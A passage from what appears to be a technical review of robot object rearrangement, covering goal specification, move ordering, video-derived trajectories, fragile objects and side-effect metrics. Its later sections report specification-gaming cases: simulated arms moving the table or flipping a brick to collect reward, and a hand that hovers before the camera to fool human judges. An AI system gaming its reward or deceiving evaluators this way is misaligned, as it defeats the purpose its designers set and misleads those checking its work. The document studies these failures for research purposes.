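Leaving out the grasp also has an advantage, because the same goal can serve different robots. A suction cup could hold the mug by its outer wall and hang it at the same target pose as a two-finger gripper. If the goal specified a hand pose instead, each type of hand would need its own goal. A similar separation let Xie and colleagues train their pushing policy with a simplified fingertip instead of a full robot, then use it on a real arm without retraining.

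Knowledge of which grasps work transfers less easily from one hand to another. Qin and colleagues trained their regrasp planner separately for three grippers and three suction cups, then tested each version with every hand. For a bottle, suction cups could use the intermediate poses proposed by gripper-trained versions at most 3% of the time, while grippers could use those proposed by suction-trained versions 21% to 49% of the time. They explain that a suction cup can hold most of the places where a gripper can, while a gripper also needs room for its fingers on both sides.

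Liu and colleagues moved their grasp-ranking network from the simulated arm to a different real arm without retraining it. The robot completed 13 of 27 placements. In 11 of the other 14, the arm couldn't carry out any of the network's five top-ranked grasps, although in at least three of these the network had ranked a workable grasp lower.

Two of those three cases involved a can. Turning a can about its axis gives an equivalent target pose, but the hand holding it turns too, so the arm may be able to reach one pose and not another. A robot that accepts only one of these poses rules out grasps that would work with the others.

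If the robot will release the object, it seems better to leave the grasp out of the goal, provided that the robot checks its grasps against the target before picking anything up. For handovers and tools, the goal needs some information about the grasp, but this can be a condition rather than a hand pose. For the knife, the condition could be that the handle stays free, so a gripper might hold the back of the blade and a suction cup its flat side.

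## Does the target determine the order and route of the moves?

The order of the moves depends on where the objects start as well as on where they should end. Suppose a robot with one arm has to swap a cup and a bowl on a table. Each object stands on the other's target, so the robot has to set one aside, move the other to its target, and then move the first to its own. The swap takes three moves and a temporary spot, although the goal lists only two target poses. If both objects had started on a nearby shelf, the robot could have reached the same two poses in two moves, in either order.

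### Dependency graphs

Han, Stiffler and colleagues (2017) describe such problems with a dependency graph in *Complexity Results and Fast Methods for Optimal Tabletop Rearrangement with Overhand Grasps*. Each object is a node, and an arrow runs from object A to object B if A's target overlaps B's current position, so B has to be moved away before A can be placed. In the swap, arrows run both ways between the two objects.

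If no path of arrows leads back to its starting point, the robot needs to move each object only once, and roboticists call the problem monotone. The robot can begin with any object that has no outgoing arrows, because that object's target is clear. Moving this object removes it from the graph, and the robot then looks for another object with no outgoing arrows. If the arrows contain a cycle, at least one object has to move twice, so n objects take at least n + 1 moves.

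Suppose four objects, A to D, have to trade places. If A belongs where B stands, B where C stands, C where D stands and D where A stands, they form a single cycle. The robot sets A aside, moves D, C and B to their targets in that order, and then moves A to its target, for a total of five moves. If A swaps with B and C swaps with D instead, there are two cycles. The robot has to set aside one object from each, so the task takes six moves.

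The robot also has more shortest plans to choose from with two swaps than with a single cycle. In the single cycle, the choice of which object to set aside determines the order of the remaining moves, so there are only four shortest plans. With two swaps there are 80, because the robot can set aside either object of each pair and can interleave the two swaps in 20 ways. If the temporary spots are all off the table, only eight of the 80 plans need just one spot. All 80 end in the same arrangement, so they all get the same score if the score is based on the final state.

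In general, the smallest number of moves is n plus the size of the minimum feedback vertex set, which is the smallest set of objects whose removal would break every cycle. This formula holds when the robot lifts each object from above, clear of the others, and the temporary spots are off the table. On a shelf that opens only at the front, an object can block the way to a target without standing on it, so the graph would need more arrows.

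### How hard is it to find the best order?

With enough room off the table, finding some order is easy. The robot can set aside all the objects except one, move that one to its target, and then move the rest to theirs. This takes 2n − 1 moves for n objects. Finding the best order can be much harder. The best order might minimise the distance the robot's hand travels, the number of moves, or the number of temporary spots used at the same time.

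Han and colleagues studied the first two of these problems, and Gao, Feng and colleagues (2023) studied the last in *Minimizing Running Buffers for Tabletop Object Rearrangement*. All three are NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly, and that such a method would also quickly solve a large class of other difficult problems. The proofs cover objects that stand on a flat surface, without stacking, and that the robot grasps from above.

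| What the robot minimises | What else the theorem assumes |
|---|---|
| Distance the hand travels | No target overlaps any object's starting spot |
| Number of moves, then distance | Targets can overlap starting spots, and temporary spots are off the table |
| Largest number of objects set aside at once | As above, and the robot sets each object aside at most once |

Without overlaps, the robot can move the objects in any order, and the order affects only the length of the trip. If every object starts right next to its target, finding the shortest trip is the travelling salesperson problem, because the hand has to visit every object.

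NP-hardness describes how solving time grows in the worst cases, and many practical problems are small. In tests with randomly generated dependency graphs, Han and colleagues found the minimum number of moves for more than 30 objects in a few seconds, so NP-hardness is not a serious obstacle for a table with ten dishes.

Temporary space can matter more than the number of moves, because running out of it can make the task impossible. Ten separate swaps take ten temporary placements but need only one temporary spot, because the robot can finish one swap before it starts the next. In contrast, suppose six thin sticks lie side by side and have to end up side by side in the same area, turned 90 degrees. Every target crosses every starting spot, so the robot needs room to set aside five sticks at once before it can put any stick in its final place.

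Round cans of equal size are less troublesome. Gao and colleagues proved that some arrangements of n such cans need a number of temporary spots that grows at least as fast as √n, even if the cans are interchangeable. For interchangeable cans, they also gave a fast algorithm that never needs more than a constant times √n spots. The constant in their proof is about 109, so this bound is larger than the number of cans until there are nearly 12,000. It shows how the number of spots grows, but it is too loose to be useful for a kitchen table. For cans with individual targets, they don't know whether √n spots would always be enough, and they suspect not.

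Their search algorithms are more useful in practice. They find the exact minimum number of spots for more than a hundred objects, and random arrangements usually need only a few.

However, saving space can require more moves. In one example with ten thin blocks, the robot can solve the problem with three temporary placements. If it has only two spots for temporary placements, it needs four placements, and so one more move. The target poses are the same in both cases, so someone has to decide whether space or time matters more.

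Such limits are common in practice. *Planning for Tabletop Object Rearrangement* (2024) notes that the temporary space outside the work area is often limited.

### Finding an order from point clouds

To draw a dependency graph, a program needs the outline of every object at its start and at its target. A robot that has only camera data must first separate the objects and work out which one belongs where. Qureshi, Mousavian and colleagues (2021), in *NeRP*, described an early system that did this for unfamiliar objects. It receives the current scene and the target scene, and chooses each move as follows:

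1. It separates both scenes into objects and matches them by appearance.
2. One network scores which object to move next.
3. A second network proposes many possible shifts for that object. Some lead to its target and others to an empty spot where it can wait.
4. Two more networks reject shifts that would cause a collision and score the rest.
5. The program imagines several sequences of such moves and carries out the first move of the best one.

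The robot then looks at the scene again and replans. Qureshi and colleagues trained the networks on 7,000 simulated problems with five objects, in which another object occupied each target.

On 500 new problems of the same kind, NeRP succeeded 94.6% of the time and took 7.0 moves on average, which is close to the minimum. If every target is exactly another object's old spot, five objects form either one cycle, which needs six moves, or a pair and a trio, which need seven. A hand-written planner with exact models of the objects succeeded 90.7% of the time and took 8.4 moves, partly because it chose objects at random. NeRP had trained only with five objects but solved 87.5% of problems with eight.

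A target pose gives an object one destination, but an object that must first be set aside can go in many places. NeRP therefore varies its proposals by randomly switching off parts of the second network. Without this randomness, success fell to 36.9% because the system couldn't find places to set objects aside.

NeRP moved objects without rotating them, and most of its simulated trials moved the objects directly, without a robot arm. On a real robot, it often failed because it segmented the objects incorrectly or matched them with the wrong targets. Qureshi and colleagues showed real swaps and sorting tasks but reported no success rate for them.

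A tower's target poses determine part of the order, because each block must be placed after the one below it. The starting arrangement also affects the order, since the robot may have to take apart an existing stack. SPOT, the planner in *Planning from Point Clouds over Continuous Actions for Multi-object Rearrangement*, handles both by searching over motions of the objects' point clouds.

At each step of the search, one network suggests which object to move. TAX-PoseD, the placement method described earlier, then suggests where it could go. The program applies the motion to the object's points and treats the resulting cloud as a new state. It uses A* search, which always continues from the state with the lowest value of

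f = g + h

where g is the cost of the moves so far and h estimates how much work remains. The cost g rises if the object would overlap others or if the move is unlike those in the demonstrations. It also rises if a third network predicts that the real result would differ from the imagined one, as when the robot moves a plate with a cup still on it. When the robot stacks coloured blocks, h is the number of blocks that are out of place.

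With three blocks and ten suggested placements for each, there are 30 possible first moves. SPOT never moves the same block twice in a row, so each later move has 20 options, which makes 240,000 possible four-move sequences. For problems that required four moves, the search generated 1,711 states on average.

The table shows how often a simulated arm completed the stack. The greedy version used the same suggestions and estimate h, but at each step took the move that looked best. 3D Diffusion Policy maps point clouds directly to arm movements and was trained on 23 demonstrations of the task.

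| Fewest moves required | SPOT | Greedy version | 3D Diffusion Policy | SPOT's average search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 43% | 13% | 11 s |
| 3 | 58% | 7% | 0% | 32 s |
| 4 | 30% | 0% | 0% | 49 s |

The greedy version failed, which is good evidence that the search itself matters. Lifting a block out of the way can leave the number of misplaced blocks unchanged, so a program that looks only one move ahead is unlikely to choose that move.

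On a larger set of block problems, SPOT found a plan in 88% of trials, but the arm completed the task in only 63%. Suggested placements were sometimes too imprecise, and objects hidden from the cameras made collisions hard to predict. Unlike NeRP, SPOT also doesn't look again between moves, so it can't correct an early mistake. On a real table with plates, bowls and a cup, SPOT found a plan for all 14 starting arrangements, and the robot completed 86% of them.

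SPOT's goal is a yes-or-no test that someone has to write for each task, along with the estimate h. In the table task, any arrangement with all the dishes stacked on one plate passes. The search collects up to ten acceptable end states and keeps the plan with the least predicted overlap between objects. It therefore chooses the final arrangement and the order of the moves together, which a planner with one fixed target pose for each object can't do.

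### The way into a bookshelf

Even with only one object to move, a target pose can leave out the route the object needs to take. For example, a book that belongs in a gap between two others on a shelf has to line up with the gap from the front and then move straight back. If it moved in a direct line from the table to the target pose, it would probably hit the shelf or a neighbouring book.

RPDiff, the method in *Shelving, Stacking, Hanging*, predicts the book's final pose but not its approach. In the simulated tests, a controller pushed the book in from a "pre-placement" pose, and prior knowledge about the task and the objects determined where that pose was. In general, if t∗ is the target position, a is the direction of insertion and d is a distance, the robot can start from

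t_pre = t∗ − da

with the object already turned the right way. For the shelf, a points towards the back, and d has to be greater than the depth of the book. For the hanging mug, a runs along the peg. As with TAX-DPD, RPDiff's simulated success rates therefore don't test whether a robot could find the approach.

A motion planner could in principle find the approach, because the shelf and the neighbouring books leave only one way in. But the passage may be very narrow. If the gap is 3 cm wide and the book is 2.6 cm thick and 15 cm deep, the book has 2 mm of clearance on each side and can turn by only about 1.5° once inside. A planner that tries random poses will rarely find one that fits. If the point cloud shows each neighbour 2 mm too close, the planner will find no way in. If the cloud is missing the shelf's back panel, the planner may try to bring the book in from behind.

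In other tasks, many routes are physically possible but only some achieve the purpose. To water a plant, a robot has to carry a cup to the pot and keep it tilted while the water runs out. If the cup then returns to where it started, its target pose is the same as its starting pose, so a robot that does nothing would pass a test that checks only the final pose.

### A series of targets from a generated video

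One way to restore the route is to give each point of the object a target at every moment. The robot then tries to minimise

J = Σₜ Σᵢ ‖xᵢ(t) − pᵢ(t)‖²

where xᵢ(t) is the position of point i at time t, and pᵢ(t) is where it should be at that time. Keeping only the last moment turns this back into an ordinary target point cloud with known correspondences.

Someone or something has to supply the positions pᵢ(t). Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *NovaFlow*, take them from a video generator, a network that produces a short film from a starting picture and a written instruction. The system needs no demonstrations of the task. It works in five steps:

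1. It generates several videos of the task, starting from the robot's own camera image.
2. It estimates depth in every frame and corrects the scale using the robot's depth camera.
3. It tracks points through each video in three dimensions and keeps those on the object.
4. It draws each resulting motion on the first image, and a vision-language model picks the most plausible one.
5. It converts the chosen motion into a path for the arm.

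For a rigid object, the last step uses registration to find the object's pose in each frame, and a firm grasp then determines the pose of the hand. For a rope, the program predicts how the material will respond to the arm and chooses movements that keep J small. Li and colleagues suggest that intermediate targets make this easier than aiming only for the final shape, but they didn't compare the two in tests.

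On real robots, NovaFlow hung a mug, placed a cup on a saucer, watered a plant, opened a drawer and straightened a rope. It also inserted a block into a hole, which required accuracy of about a millimetre. For the block task, Li and colleagues compared two video generators and also tried adding a picture of the finished state to the input of one of them.

| Video generator | Picture of the finished state | Usable videos | Task success |
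|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.1 | Yes | 46% | 80% |
| Wan 2.1 | No | 15% | 40% |
| Veo | No | 75% | 80% |

The final picture made a large difference with the weaker generator, Wan, so a route and a final target can complement each other. The stronger generator reached the same success rate without the picture.

The program generated eight videos for each trial. If each video independently has a 15% chance of being usable, at least one is usable in about 73% of trials. The robot succeeded in only 40% of trials, so choosing the wrong video or failing during the movement probably accounts for much of the difference. Across all the tasks, grasping and carrying out the motion caused the most failures. The robot follows the planned path without correcting it as it moves. Producing the path took about two minutes with Veo and twelve with Wan.

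*Dream2Flow* (Dharmarajan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar method but follows the points directly, without first converting them into rigid motions. It also uses the video to help choose a grasp, picking the candidate closest to the thumb of the generated hand. The robot put bread in a bowl in 8 of 10 trials, opened a toaster oven in 8 and covered a bowl with a scarf in 3. A version that followed rigid motions fitted to the same points succeeded in 6, 6 and 1, respectively. Ten trials are too few to establish a difference on any single task, but a rigid motion is clearly a poor approximation of how a scarf moves.

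Over 60 real trials, Dharmarajan and colleagues attribute 12 failures to the generated video, four to extracting the motion from it and four to the robot's movements. In half of the 12, an object changed shape implausibly or a new one appeared. Success with the oven depended heavily on the video generator, at 8 in 10 trials with Veo 3, 4 in 10 with Kling 2.1 and 2 in 10 with Wan 2.1. The two weaker generators sometimes showed the door turning about the wrong axis. In those trials the route to the open position was wrong, though a target pose for the open door would have been correct.

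NovaFlow and Dream2Flow had different main causes of failure. NovaFlow's selection among several videos may explain some of the difference, but the tasks and robots also differed.

Specifying the object's route still leaves the robot free to choose its own movements. In simulation, Dharmarajan and colleagues rewarded policies according to how far a door had moved through the motion shown in the video. A fixed arm, a four-legged robot with an arm and a humanoid each learned to open the door, succeeding in at least 94 of 100 trials. The four-legged robot moved its body to reach further, while the humanoid pulled the handle with the space between its fingers and palm.

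The reward matches the door's current position to the moment in the video when the door was closest to that position, so the robot has to follow the sequence but not the timing. This works well for a door that only opens. It could be ambiguous for the watering cup, which passes through the same positions on its way to the pot and back.

Generating a complete video is slow, and much of the video is irrelevant to the object's motion. *DreamTraj* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2026) stops the generator after 16 of its 40 steps, before it has produced a picture. A small network then estimates about two seconds of the object's motion from the generator's internal activity. This is 4.6 times faster than generating the full video and extracting the motion from it.

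The median error was 6.4 cm over the whole motion, 9.5 cm at the end and 24.6° in rotation. Some of this error may be harmless, because the score compares each prediction with one particular motion, and a different route could also have worked. But a mug that ends 9.5 cm from its target will miss the peg. At this accuracy, a prediction could supply the general route, and a separate target pose could guide the last few centimetres.

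### When the order is part of the task

Target poses don't always determine the order of the moves. Suppose a robot has to glue a lid onto a box. At the end, the box is on the table, the lid is on the box and the glue bottle is back in its place. These three poses are the same whether the robot applied the glue before putting the lid on, ran it over the top afterwards, or never opened the bottle. The dependency graph doesn't set the order either, since it has no arrow between the bottle and the lid when the bottle doesn't stand where the lid has to go.

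Nothing in the geometry here prevents the robot from putting the lid on first. The same is true when a robot has to wipe a table before laying a cloth over it, or wash a plate before putting it in the cupboard. In the swap, by contrast, a planner can work out the order from the start and target poses, and in the tower, gravity rules out the wrong order.

The person who sets the task can add the missing order as another arrow, from the lid to the gluing, but a planner has to treat this arrow differently from the others. If a cup blocks a bowl's target, the robot only has to set the cup aside before placing the bowl. Setting the glue bottle aside does not let the robot place the lid, because this arrow stands for an action that the robot has to complete first.

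A generated video could also supply the order, if it shows the gluing before the lid. But in each of the main real-robot tests of NovaFlow and Dream2Flow, the robot followed the motion of a single object, so these tests are little evidence that the method works for sequences like this one.

Another option is to divide the task into two goals, first glue along the rim of the box and then the lid on top. The robot has to check the first goal before it starts the second, because once the lid is on, a camera cannot see whether there is glue underneath.

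## What happens to fragile objects and to everything the target does not mention?

An egg and a stone of the same shape have the same target point cloud, because the cloud records only where a surface should be. Their target poses can also be identical. A robot that has learned to put such stones in a bowl can receive the same goal for an egg and crush the egg.

Suppose the egg weighs 60 g and cracks under a force of 30 N. To hold an object of mass m between two fingers, each finger has to press with at least

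F = mg / 2μ

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ is the coefficient of friction. If μ is 0.5, the egg needs 0.6 N and a 150 g stone needs 1.5 N. A grip of 5 N holds both safely, while a grip of 40 N holds the stone and breaks the egg.

The way the object lands matters too. If the robot lets go at height h and the surface stops the object over a distance s, the average contact force is

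F = mg(h/s + 1)

An egg that falls 15 cm onto a hard table and stops within 1 mm experiences a force of about 89 N. On a foam pad that stops it over 2 cm, the force is about 5 N. If the robot lowers the egg all the way to the table, the force is only the egg's weight, 0.6 N. The final pose can be the same in all three cases. A smashed egg would change the point cloud, but a hairline crack is too narrow for most depth cameras to detect.

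### The vase in the way

A target for one object also contains no information about the rest of the room. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot moving a box from one side of a room to the other, with a vase of water in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, and the quickest way to do so is to knock over the vase, it will probably knock it over.

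Subtracting points for breaking the vase would not stop the robot from shorting out an electrical socket or damaging a wall, and Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone could list every such possibility. They call these unwanted changes negative side effects. A goal that covers one part of a large environment implicitly gives everything else no weight, so a robot can do major damage elsewhere for even a tiny advantage in its task. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be harmful on average, because people have often arranged their surroundings the way they like them.

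### Targets met in unintended ways

Sometimes a robot moves an object to its target in a way the designer did not intend. Krakovna (2018), in *Specification gaming examples in AI*, began a list of systems that met their stated goal without achieving its purpose. A later copy of the list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, includes a simulated arm that was supposed to slide a block to a target position on a table but moved the table instead. The entry cites Chopra's 2018 bug report for a task called FetchPush.

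The goal in FetchPush consists of the block's desired x, y and z coordinates, according to Farama's documentation. OpenAI's *Ingredients for robotics research* gives the default reward as 0 if the object is within tolerance of its goal and −1 otherwise. Moving the table until the block on it reaches the goal therefore earns full reward. A full target pose in the world frame wouldn't prevent this, but a target relative to the table would, because the block doesn't move relative to the table. The one-sentence entry doesn't say how often the arm did this, so it is evidence that the loophole existed but not that it was common.

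The second case is better documented. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. The arm learned nothing when rewarded only for the finished stack, so they added smaller rewards for reaching and grasping. In one version, the arm flipped the brick over instead of lifting it. Popov and colleagues explain that the grasping reward used the wrong reference point on the brick. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, add that the reward depended on the height of the brick's underside, which rises when the brick is upside down.

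A full target pose would have ruled out this solution, since the flipped brick is 180° from its intended orientation and isn't on the other brick. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a similar repair, which is to require that the top of the brick be above its underside and that the underside line up with the top of the other brick. Popov and colleagues found the error while designing the reward, and their final policy stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials.

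The arm also sometimes held the brick without stacking it, because stacking would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. A better description of the final state would not have fixed this, since the problem lay in the rewards for the intermediate steps.

A robot could also exploit a success test based on a single camera view. Krakovna and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a simulated hand trained on human judgements of its grasps learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding it.

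### The "do no harm" test

Batra and colleagues argue that a robot shouldn't count as successful if it puts the right objects in place but makes a mess of the rest of the scene. They add a pass-or-fail test called "do no harm". A robot that fails it scores zero, however many objects it placed correctly.

The task designer decides what the test contains. The simplest test checks that every object outside the task is still where it was, for example by requiring a minimum overlap (IoU) between its starting and final poses. The designer can also set a separate limit for each object, since some may be free to move. Batra and colleagues suggest that the test could also limit an object's acceleration or the force on it.

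These checks detect different kinds of harm. The last row of the table uses an example from *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020).

| Event | Check on displacement | Check on acceleration or force |
|---|---|---|
| The robot knocks a vase onto the floor | Fails | Fails |
| The robot cracks a glass without moving it far | Passes | Fails |
| The robot slowly slides a book 20 cm | Fails | Passes |
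| The robot dirties a rug by pushing a box over it | Passes | Passes |

A force check also needs a suitable limit for each object. If the stone fell 15 cm and stopped within 1 mm, the force on it would exceed 200 N, but it would probably survive. With a limit low enough to protect the egg, the check would classify this fall as harmful.

Scoring zero for any failure makes the test stricter in cluttered rooms. Suppose a robot has an independent 1% chance of disturbing each object outside the task. It passes about 90% of the time with 10 such objects, 61% with 50 and 37% with 100. The robot is equally careful in all three rooms, so scores from rooms with different amounts of clutter aren't directly comparable.

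### How much do scores fall?

*ManipulaTHOR* (Ehsani, Han and colleagues, 2021) added a simulated arm to the robots in AI2-THOR, the simulator used for room rearrangement. In its task, ArmPointNav, a robot in a kitchen has to find an object, pick it up and carry it to target coordinates. Grasping is automatic when the object touches a sphere at the end of the arm. *ManipulaTHOR* reports both ordinary success and success without disturbance, which requires that neither the arm nor the robot's body collides with or moves anything else.

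*Towards Disturbance-Free Visual Mobile Manipulation* (Ni, Ehsani and colleagues, 2021) reports a baseline policy that succeeded in 62% of trials, but in only 30% without disturbing anything. So it disturbed something in about half of its successes. In one example, a trained robot carried a pot from the stove to the dining table. On the way it knocked a toaster and a coffee maker off the worktop, then pushed the coffee maker across the kitchen.

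Ni and colleagues then improved the network and trained it for longer with the same reward. Success rose to 82.7%, but success without disturbance rose only to 35.5%. The share of successes that involved a disturbance grew from 52% to 57%, so the robot had become much better at delivering the object but no more careful. They also point out that a popular score can encourage collisions because it gives more credit for shorter paths.

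Checking for collisions takes computing time. Ehsani and colleagues trained their robot with an arm at 300 simulation steps per second. On the same computer, training ran at about 800 steps per second for a robot with no arm and only rudimentary collision checks.

The "fixed strict" score for room rearrangement in AI2-THOR includes a do-no-harm test. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (Deitke, Batra and colleagues, 2022) reports that the best score rose in 2022 from about 9% to 24% in the one-phase variant and from less than 1% to about 15% in the two-phase variant. These scores also depend on how many misplaced objects the robot restores, so they don't show how much of the remaining failure comes from harm.

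Habitat 2.0's limit on accumulated contact force can detect rough handling that leaves everything in place, but a total doesn't distinguish one hard blow from many light touches. If the limit were 5,000 N, summed over time steps, a robot that leaned on a worktop with 10 N for 500 steps would reach it, while a single 100 N blow that smashed a glass would use only 2% of it. To protect fragile objects, a benchmark would also need a limit on peak force, preferably one for each object.

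### Making every object part of the goal

A designer could try to prevent side effects by giving every object in the room a target pose, using the current pose for anything that shouldn't move. In a kitchen with 60 movable objects, the goal would grow from six numbers for one object to 360, and the robot would have to detect and track all 60.

Such a goal also counts harmless changes as errors, such as pushing a chair 10 cm back from the table or moving a pair of shoes out of a doorway. If somebody picked up a newspaper while the robot was working, the robot would have a reason to take it away and put it back. Amodei and colleagues point out that a robot penalised for any difference from the starting state would likewise resist changes made by other people, and even changes that would have happened naturally.

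Sometimes the robot has to move an object that isn't part of the task. In one ArmPointNav scene, a bowl blocks the way to a tomato. A robot that moves the bowl can't succeed without disturbance under Ehsani and colleagues' definition. Ni and colleagues compare only the positions at the start and end, so the robot can move the bowl and put it back.

In a navigation contest described by Deitke and colleagues, robots travel through homes with shoes, toys and other clutter on the floor, and they may push light objects aside. Their score depends on whether they reach the destination and how much they disturb along the way. The best methods scored about 0.5. Over two years, entrants reached the destination more often, while disturbance stayed about the same. Some robots still failed because they moved too cautiously to clear a path in time.

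Even a complete list of poses wouldn't protect the egg, since a robot can crack it and leave it exactly where it was.

### Penalising disturbance during training

Ni and colleagues tested a more flexible approach, in which the robot loses reward for moving other objects. At each step, the reward becomes

r′ₜ = rₜ + λ(dₜ₋₁ − dₜ)

where rₜ is the ordinary reward and dₜ is the total distance of all the other objects from their starting positions. The constant λ sets the size of the penalty. If the robot moves a bowl 20 cm, it loses 0.2λ, and if it later puts the bowl back, it regains the same amount. Without discounting, only the final displacement would matter.

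However, training discounts rewards, giving each one 0.99 times the weight of the one before. If the robot returns the bowl after 10 steps, about 10% of the penalty remains, and after 100 steps, 63% remains. Training therefore penalizes even temporary moves and favors putting objects back quickly.

When Ni and colleagues used this reward from the beginning, the robot often learned to end the episode early, which avoided disturbing anything but left the task undone. Training first without the penalty and adding it later gave much better results. The results in the last three rows of the table come from the same amount of training.

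| Policy | Success | Success without disturbance | Share of successes without disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original baseline | 62% | 30% | 48% |
| Improved network, no penalty | 82.7% | 35.5% | 43% |
| Penalty from the beginning | 18.0% | 10.5% | 58% |
| Penalty added in a second stage | 80.1% | 46.5% | 58% |

The penalty raised the share of careful successes to 58% with either schedule. The two-stage schedule mattered because it preserved the robot's ability to do the task. A standard method that treats disturbance as a constraint and adjusts the penalty automatically scored more than 30 percentage points lower than two-stage training on success without disturbance. Ni and colleagues also found that learning improved when the network had to predict whether its next action would disturb something.

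This is good evidence that a penalty can reduce side effects, but the robot still disturbed something in 42% of its successes. The penalty also depends on how far objects move, not on how badly they are damaged. The robot therefore receives a larger penalty for sliding a book one metre along a worktop than for knocking a vase 80 cm to the floor, and no penalty for cracking a glass in place.

Outside a simulator, the robot would have to measure disturbance with its own sensors, which can create new loopholes. *Specification Gaming Examples* includes an anecdote about a Roomba vacuum cleaner whose owner rewarded it for speed and penalised it for hitting its bumper sensors. It learned to drive backwards, because it had no bumpers on the back.

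### Which changes should count?

A program can avoid penalizing the robot for changes it didn't cause by comparing the room with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing. The robot would then not be penalized if a person picked up a newspaper. But Amodei and colleagues note that "doing nothing" can be hard to define, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it. They suggest comparing the robot's plan with a safe but inefficient one instead. The result also depends on how the program represents the room. For example, a spinning fan could count as unchanged or as constantly changing.

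Some changes are worse because nobody can undo them. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) tests this in a small simulated world of square tiles, where a box stands between the robot and its destination. On the shorter route, the robot pushes the box down to a tile it can't move the box back from. On the longer route, it pushes the box to the right and can still return it. If both routes move the box by one tile, a penalty based on distance is the same for both, so the program also has to check whether the change is reversible.

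Amodei and colleagues also consider penalising a robot for having too much influence over its surroundings. For example, they might prefer that a cleaning robot never bring a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it doesn't plan to use the water there. A simple version of this penalty could lead the robot to destroy a vase now to reduce its future influence over it.

Methods that limit a robot's impact are mostly proposals. *AI Safety Gridworlds* reports that they have shown promise on toy problems, which is much weaker evidence than success in a cluttered kitchen would be.

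Side effects can also be unavoidable. If the only way to the target is across a clean rug, someone has to decide whether moving the box is worth dirtying the rug. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* describes this as a trade-off between completing the task and avoiding the side effect, and notes that some side effects are mild enough to ignore.

### Clues in a tidy room

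A robot may be able to infer some of what people care about from the state in which it finds a room, as Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues proposed in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019). If people have walked past a vase for months and it is still intact, they have probably been taking care not to break it.

Suppose the robot starts with a 50% estimate that the residents care about the vase. If they didn't care, they would have a 5% chance of knocking it over each day, and if they did, a 0.1% chance. The vase would then have about a 5% chance of surviving 60 days if they didn't care and a 94% chance if they did. Finding it intact after 60 days therefore raises the robot's estimate that they care to 95%.

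This inference depends on how people use the room. If the vase stands in a corner where nobody walks, it would survive whether or not anyone cared about it, so the estimate stays at 50%. The robot also needs a reasonable model of what people do and what their actions would have changed. Without one, it might conclude that a dirty cup belongs on a desk because nobody has moved it for a week. The method is better suited to learning that an object matters than to learning how much force it can withstand.

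### Estimating fragility

The robot needs to estimate the egg's strength to choose a safe grip. Batra and colleagues suggest that rearrangement could test perceptual abilities such as predicting whether a bottle would break if dropped. This ability is difficult to learn in a simulator where nothing breaks. Ni and colleagues point out that breaking a virtual object has no inherent consequences.

A camera can pick up clues that an object is fragile, such as the shine of glass or the texture of an eggshell. But objects that look the same can behave differently, as ContactBench's outlets do, and a painted stone may look just like an egg.

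A gentle squeeze measures stiffness rather than strength. An egg barely yields before it cracks, much like a stone, while a sponge yields easily but is hard to damage. Gradually increasing the force, which worked for closing a buckle, is unsafe here because the robot may not find the egg's limit until it breaks the egg. Weight is a safer clue, since the 60 g egg is much lighter than the 150 g stone, but a hollow plastic egg would be lighter still and far less fragile.

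A language model could supply the general knowledge that eggs break and stones usually don't. It would still depend on correct recognition, so it could make the wrong choice for the painted stone. Context may help, since an egg-shaped object in a carton in the fridge is probably an egg. The robot could then use its estimate of how fragile the object is to set a force limit for its controller. FORGE, the assembly method described earlier, accepts such a limit, but a person chose it in the experiments.

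When the robot is unsure, it could treat the object as the most fragile of the likely possibilities. For an egg-shaped object, this has little downside, because a 5 N grip also holds the stone. But a robot that handled every object like an egg would drop a full one-litre bottle, because two fingers pressing with 5 N each can't hold more than about 500 g at a friction coefficient of 0.5.
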